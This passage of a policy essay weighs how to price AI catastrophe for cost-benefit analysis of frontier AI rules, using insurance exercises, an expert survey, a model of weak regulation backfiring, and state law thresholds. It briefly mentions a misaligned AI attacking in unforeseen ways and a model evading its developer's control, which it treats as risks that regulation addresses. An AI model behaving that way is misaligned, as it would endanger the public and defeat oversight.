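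The model assumes that the average loss is finite, so it excludes Weitzman's case of an unlimited expected loss. It also treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may encourage others and a failed power grid may bring down banks and transport. The authors acknowledge this, and add that a misaligned AI system might attack in a way that humans have not imagined. Terrorists could also learn from published stories. For both reasons, the agency might have to keep some stories secret, which would make its estimates harder to check.

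If the exercise worked, it would improve the estimates of the initial risk and the loss, which are the same for every rule. But it might not narrow the range, because a new story can reveal a worse disaster and raise the upper end. Underwriters also have no special knowledge of how much future generations count.

The same method might be more useful for estimating the effects of particular rules. An agency could ask underwriters to assess a story with and without a proposed rule in force. If they gave the subway attack a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 without the rule and 1 in 2,000 with it, officials would have an estimate of the rule's effectiveness and a specific argument to check. The paper's definition of mitigation already compares expected losses in this way, but the paper does not compare rules.

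### What the terrorism exercise produced

After the September 11 attacks, the US Congress created a programme under which the government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to do the same for AI. They report that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond and that the terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. At $7 million, an AI version would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 7 in a million.

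The next table adds up the insurers' answers for four attacks. The first two come from the 2024 edition of the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, and the other two come from the 2026 edition.

| Imaginary attack | Insured loss ($bn) | Part the government would pay at first ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas (2023 exercise) | 4.3 | 1.5 |
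| Atlanta (2024) | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Newark (2025) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Ashburn, Virginia (2026) | 14.6 | 4.8 |

The Atlanta attack is a car bomb containing radioactive caesium. In the Ashburn attack, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres and disable a large cloud provider with malware. Cyber losses make up $12.9 billion of the $14.6 billion in losses. The government would later recover its share through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

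Even the Ashburn loss is only about 1.5% of the $1 trillion at the bottom of the worked example's range. The law also caps combined annual payments by insurers and the government at $100 billion. Larger estimates come from other methods. The U.S. Department of the Treasury cites a commercial model in which a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack costs up to $625 billion. Carpenter and colleagues mention an attack on nuclear power plants that would cost more than $240 billion, a figure that appears to come from the Treasury's own modelling rather than the insurers' answers.

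The totals also leave out much of the harm. Small insurers do not answer this part of the exercise, and the Treasury excludes liability claims because they are hard to predict, though they made up about 12% of the losses from the September 11 attacks. More importantly, insurers count what their policies would pay, not what people would give up to avoid the harm. If the Ashburn attack killed 1,000 people, a VSL of $14.2 million would add $14.2 billion and nearly double the total.

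The Treasury does not ask how likely each attack is, so its terrorism exercise provides only half of what the method in *Dark Speculation* requires. The exercise also gives little support to the claim that underwriters would calm exaggerated fears of AI. They might do so by giving implausible stories a low probability, but the exercise has not tested this.

Each insurer estimates the cost to its own policies. The estimates add up to a fairly complete total, but they can't be checked against each other as several estimates of the same loss could, so the large number of insurers is less reassuring than it seems. The Ashburn exercise assumes that cloud services return within a week. If they would take a month, all the cyber estimates are probably too low.

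Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be global and could set off further disasters. They reply that in 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable, and that insurers now cover it nationwide. But this market depends on a government guarantee, so its success doesn't show that insurers can price an unlimited loss.

An AI version would probably give good estimates for accidents that cost billions of dollars, which would help officials assess measures that pay for themselves by preventing ordinary accidents. But it would not establish that a catastrophe costs at least $7.5 trillion, which officials in the worked example need to know to choose Rule B over Rule A.

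### Experts on which measures would work

RAND's survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. Romanosky and colleagues ran three rounds online in January and February 2025. The 24 experts considered whether each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures could encourage developers to lower the probability of a catastrophe, and how desirable and feasible it was.

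The experts were not very optimistic about any of the categories of measures. They thought the two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They thought the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, so the study recommends measures that do not depend on the federal government, such as legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems.

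By the end, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories, and they rated most of them uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. An "uncertain" rating is hard to interpret because a group can arrive at it when everyone has doubts, or when half strongly support a measure and half strongly oppose it. An official could treat the first case as weak evidence against the measure, but in the second she would need to find out why the experts disagree.

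A rule rated low for feasibility could still reduce risk. Mandatory audits, for example, might get a low rating because Congress would not pass them, companies would resist them, or auditors would miss the danger. In a cost-benefit test, only the chance that auditors would miss the danger and company resistance that continued after the law passed would lower the rule's effectiveness.

Feasibility matters to someone deciding which bill to promote. Suppose an audit law would have a net benefit of $10 billion but only a 10% chance of passing, while a disclosure law would have a net benefit of $3 billion and a 60% chance. Before campaign costs, promoting the audit law is worth $1 billion on average, and promoting the disclosure law is worth $1.8 billion. A legislature with the votes to pass either law should still choose the audit law.

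The study rates the effectiveness of particular rules, which is the right basis for ranking them, but the ratings do not narrow the numerical range. To narrow it, experts would have to give low and high estimates of the share of the initial risk that each rule removes. Asking them to compare pairs of rules would be better still, since an expert who is unsure how well either rule works may be confident that one works better. New estimates could also use newer evidence, since the study's experts had no experience with California's S.B. 53, which was not adopted until September 2025.

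### How a weak rule can reduce safety

The experts' doubts mostly concern whether rules would help enough. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a rule could make AI less safe. Their model has a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer invests first and raises safety to β₀. The specialist can then raise it further, to β₁. In the simplest version, their profits are:

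developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and δ is the developer's share of that revenue. The constants c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work, which rises faster as a company does more of it. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or for both.

Suppose r is 2, the companies split the revenue equally, and both cost constants are 1. The table shows what happens under different rules.

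| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 for the specialist | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.55 for the developer | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 for the developer, 1.1 for the specialist | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

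Without a rule, each company contributes half of the final safety level of 1. When the law requires the specialist to reach 0.9, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to do the work and still makes a small profit. The final level then falls to 0.9. In this example, any minimum between 0.75 and 1 for the specialist alone reduces safety, while a lower one has no effect. A minimum of 1.1 raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. When the rule covers both companies, safety improves and both earn more than without it.

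The example keeps the revenue split fixed, but Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over it once they know the rule. They find that weak rules can backfire in a wide range of settings, provided the developer would have invested in safety anyway and the specialist can make a profit. In their illustration with three specialists, a requirement for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe, while one for the developer alone makes all three slightly safer.

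This is a reason to be careful with laws that regulate only the uses of AI, as the European Commission's 2021 proposal did before legislators added duties for general-purpose models. The problem is much smaller for S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act, which apply to the developers of the largest models. The model also assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product. But they may pay very little extra to protect strangers from an engineered pandemic, and the developer would then have less voluntary safety work to abandon. The authors do not claim to have measured the effect in a real market.

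If a rule might increase the risk of catastrophe, a high estimate of what a catastrophe would cost no longer guarantees that the rule is better than no rule, and it makes the worst result worse. Suppose Rule B might do anything from raising the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 in 10,000 to lowering it by 3 in 10,000. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, B's net benefit lies between −$7 billion and $28 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, B loses about $2 billion at worst. Officials first need evidence that B does not increase the risk.

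### Death and damage thresholds in law

California's S.B. 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought it closer to S.B. 53.

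These numbers determine which dangers a developer's safety plan has to cover. They let legislators impose duties without agreeing on a price for catastrophe. But the law puts an incident that kills 60 people in the same category as one that kills a million, because both are above the threshold. A rule that lowers the probability of the smaller incident by 1 in 100 avoids 0.6 expected deaths, while a rule that lowers the probability of the larger one by 1 in 10,000 avoids 100.

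California's death and damage thresholds are roughly consistent at the usual VSL, but they don't value an incident's total harm, because they treat deaths and damage separately instead of adding them together. At a VSL of $14.2 million, an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would cost about $1.5 billion but meet neither threshold, while one with 51 deaths and no damage would cost about $0.7 billion and meet the death threshold.

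The maximum fine under S.B. 53 is $1 million per violation. It penalises a company for breaking a duty, whether or not anyone is harmed, so it is not an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost either.

The thresholds also leave the average loss from a catastrophic incident very uncertain. As with fat-tailed climate losses, the average depends on how quickly the probability falls each time the loss doubles. For losses between $1 billion and $100 trillion, the average is about $2 billion if the probability falls to a quarter, $13 billion if it falls to a half and $630 billion if it falls only to 71%. The same legal definition can therefore fit average losses that differ by a factor of about 300.

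A threshold could still help officials compare rules. If every developer and regulator uses the same definition, they can estimate the probability of the same event and keep comparable records of near misses. This would improve estimates of how well each rule works, though it would not narrow the range of dollar values placed on a catastrophe. Officials would also need finer categories than a single threshold provides, because a rule that prevents many incidents just above the threshold may do nothing about the largest ones.

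### Whether to study the price or the effects

The regret calculation for Rules B and C favoured research into how well the rules work over research into the price. Research into how well rules work would probably also settle more comparisons between frontier AI rules, unless officials already know that every rule does a fair amount of good. In the first row of the table below, Rule A lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, Rule B by 2.5 to 3.5, and Rule C by 2 to 3. The second row keeps the upper figures but allows each rule to have no effect. The rules' effects can vary independently, and having no rule is the fourth option.

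| What officials know about the price | What they know about the effects | Pairs settled, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $18 trillion | Each rule has a substantial minimum effect | 5 |
| Exactly $18 trillion | Each rule might have no effect | 0 |
| Between $1 trillion and $100 trillion | Exact effects, as in the original example | 1 |

If every rule has a substantial minimum effect, an exact price for catastrophe is enough to rank every pair of rules except A and C. It isn't enough to rank any pair if each rule might do nothing. Most frontier AI rules are closer to the second case, because they are new and nobody has measured how much they lower the risk. An exact price is also unrealistic, since insurers can't settle the ethical questions behind it.

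When the price of a catastrophe is so uncertain, knowing the rules' exact effects lets officials rank only one pair of options, but it can also show that a rule is not worth having. If tests showed that Rule B achieved nothing, officials could rank it below both no rule and Rule A, whatever a catastrophe would cost. A government with a limited research budget should therefore first test whether safety evaluations, audits and incident reports change what developers do. Once it has evidence of a minimum effect, a better lower bound on the price becomes much more useful.
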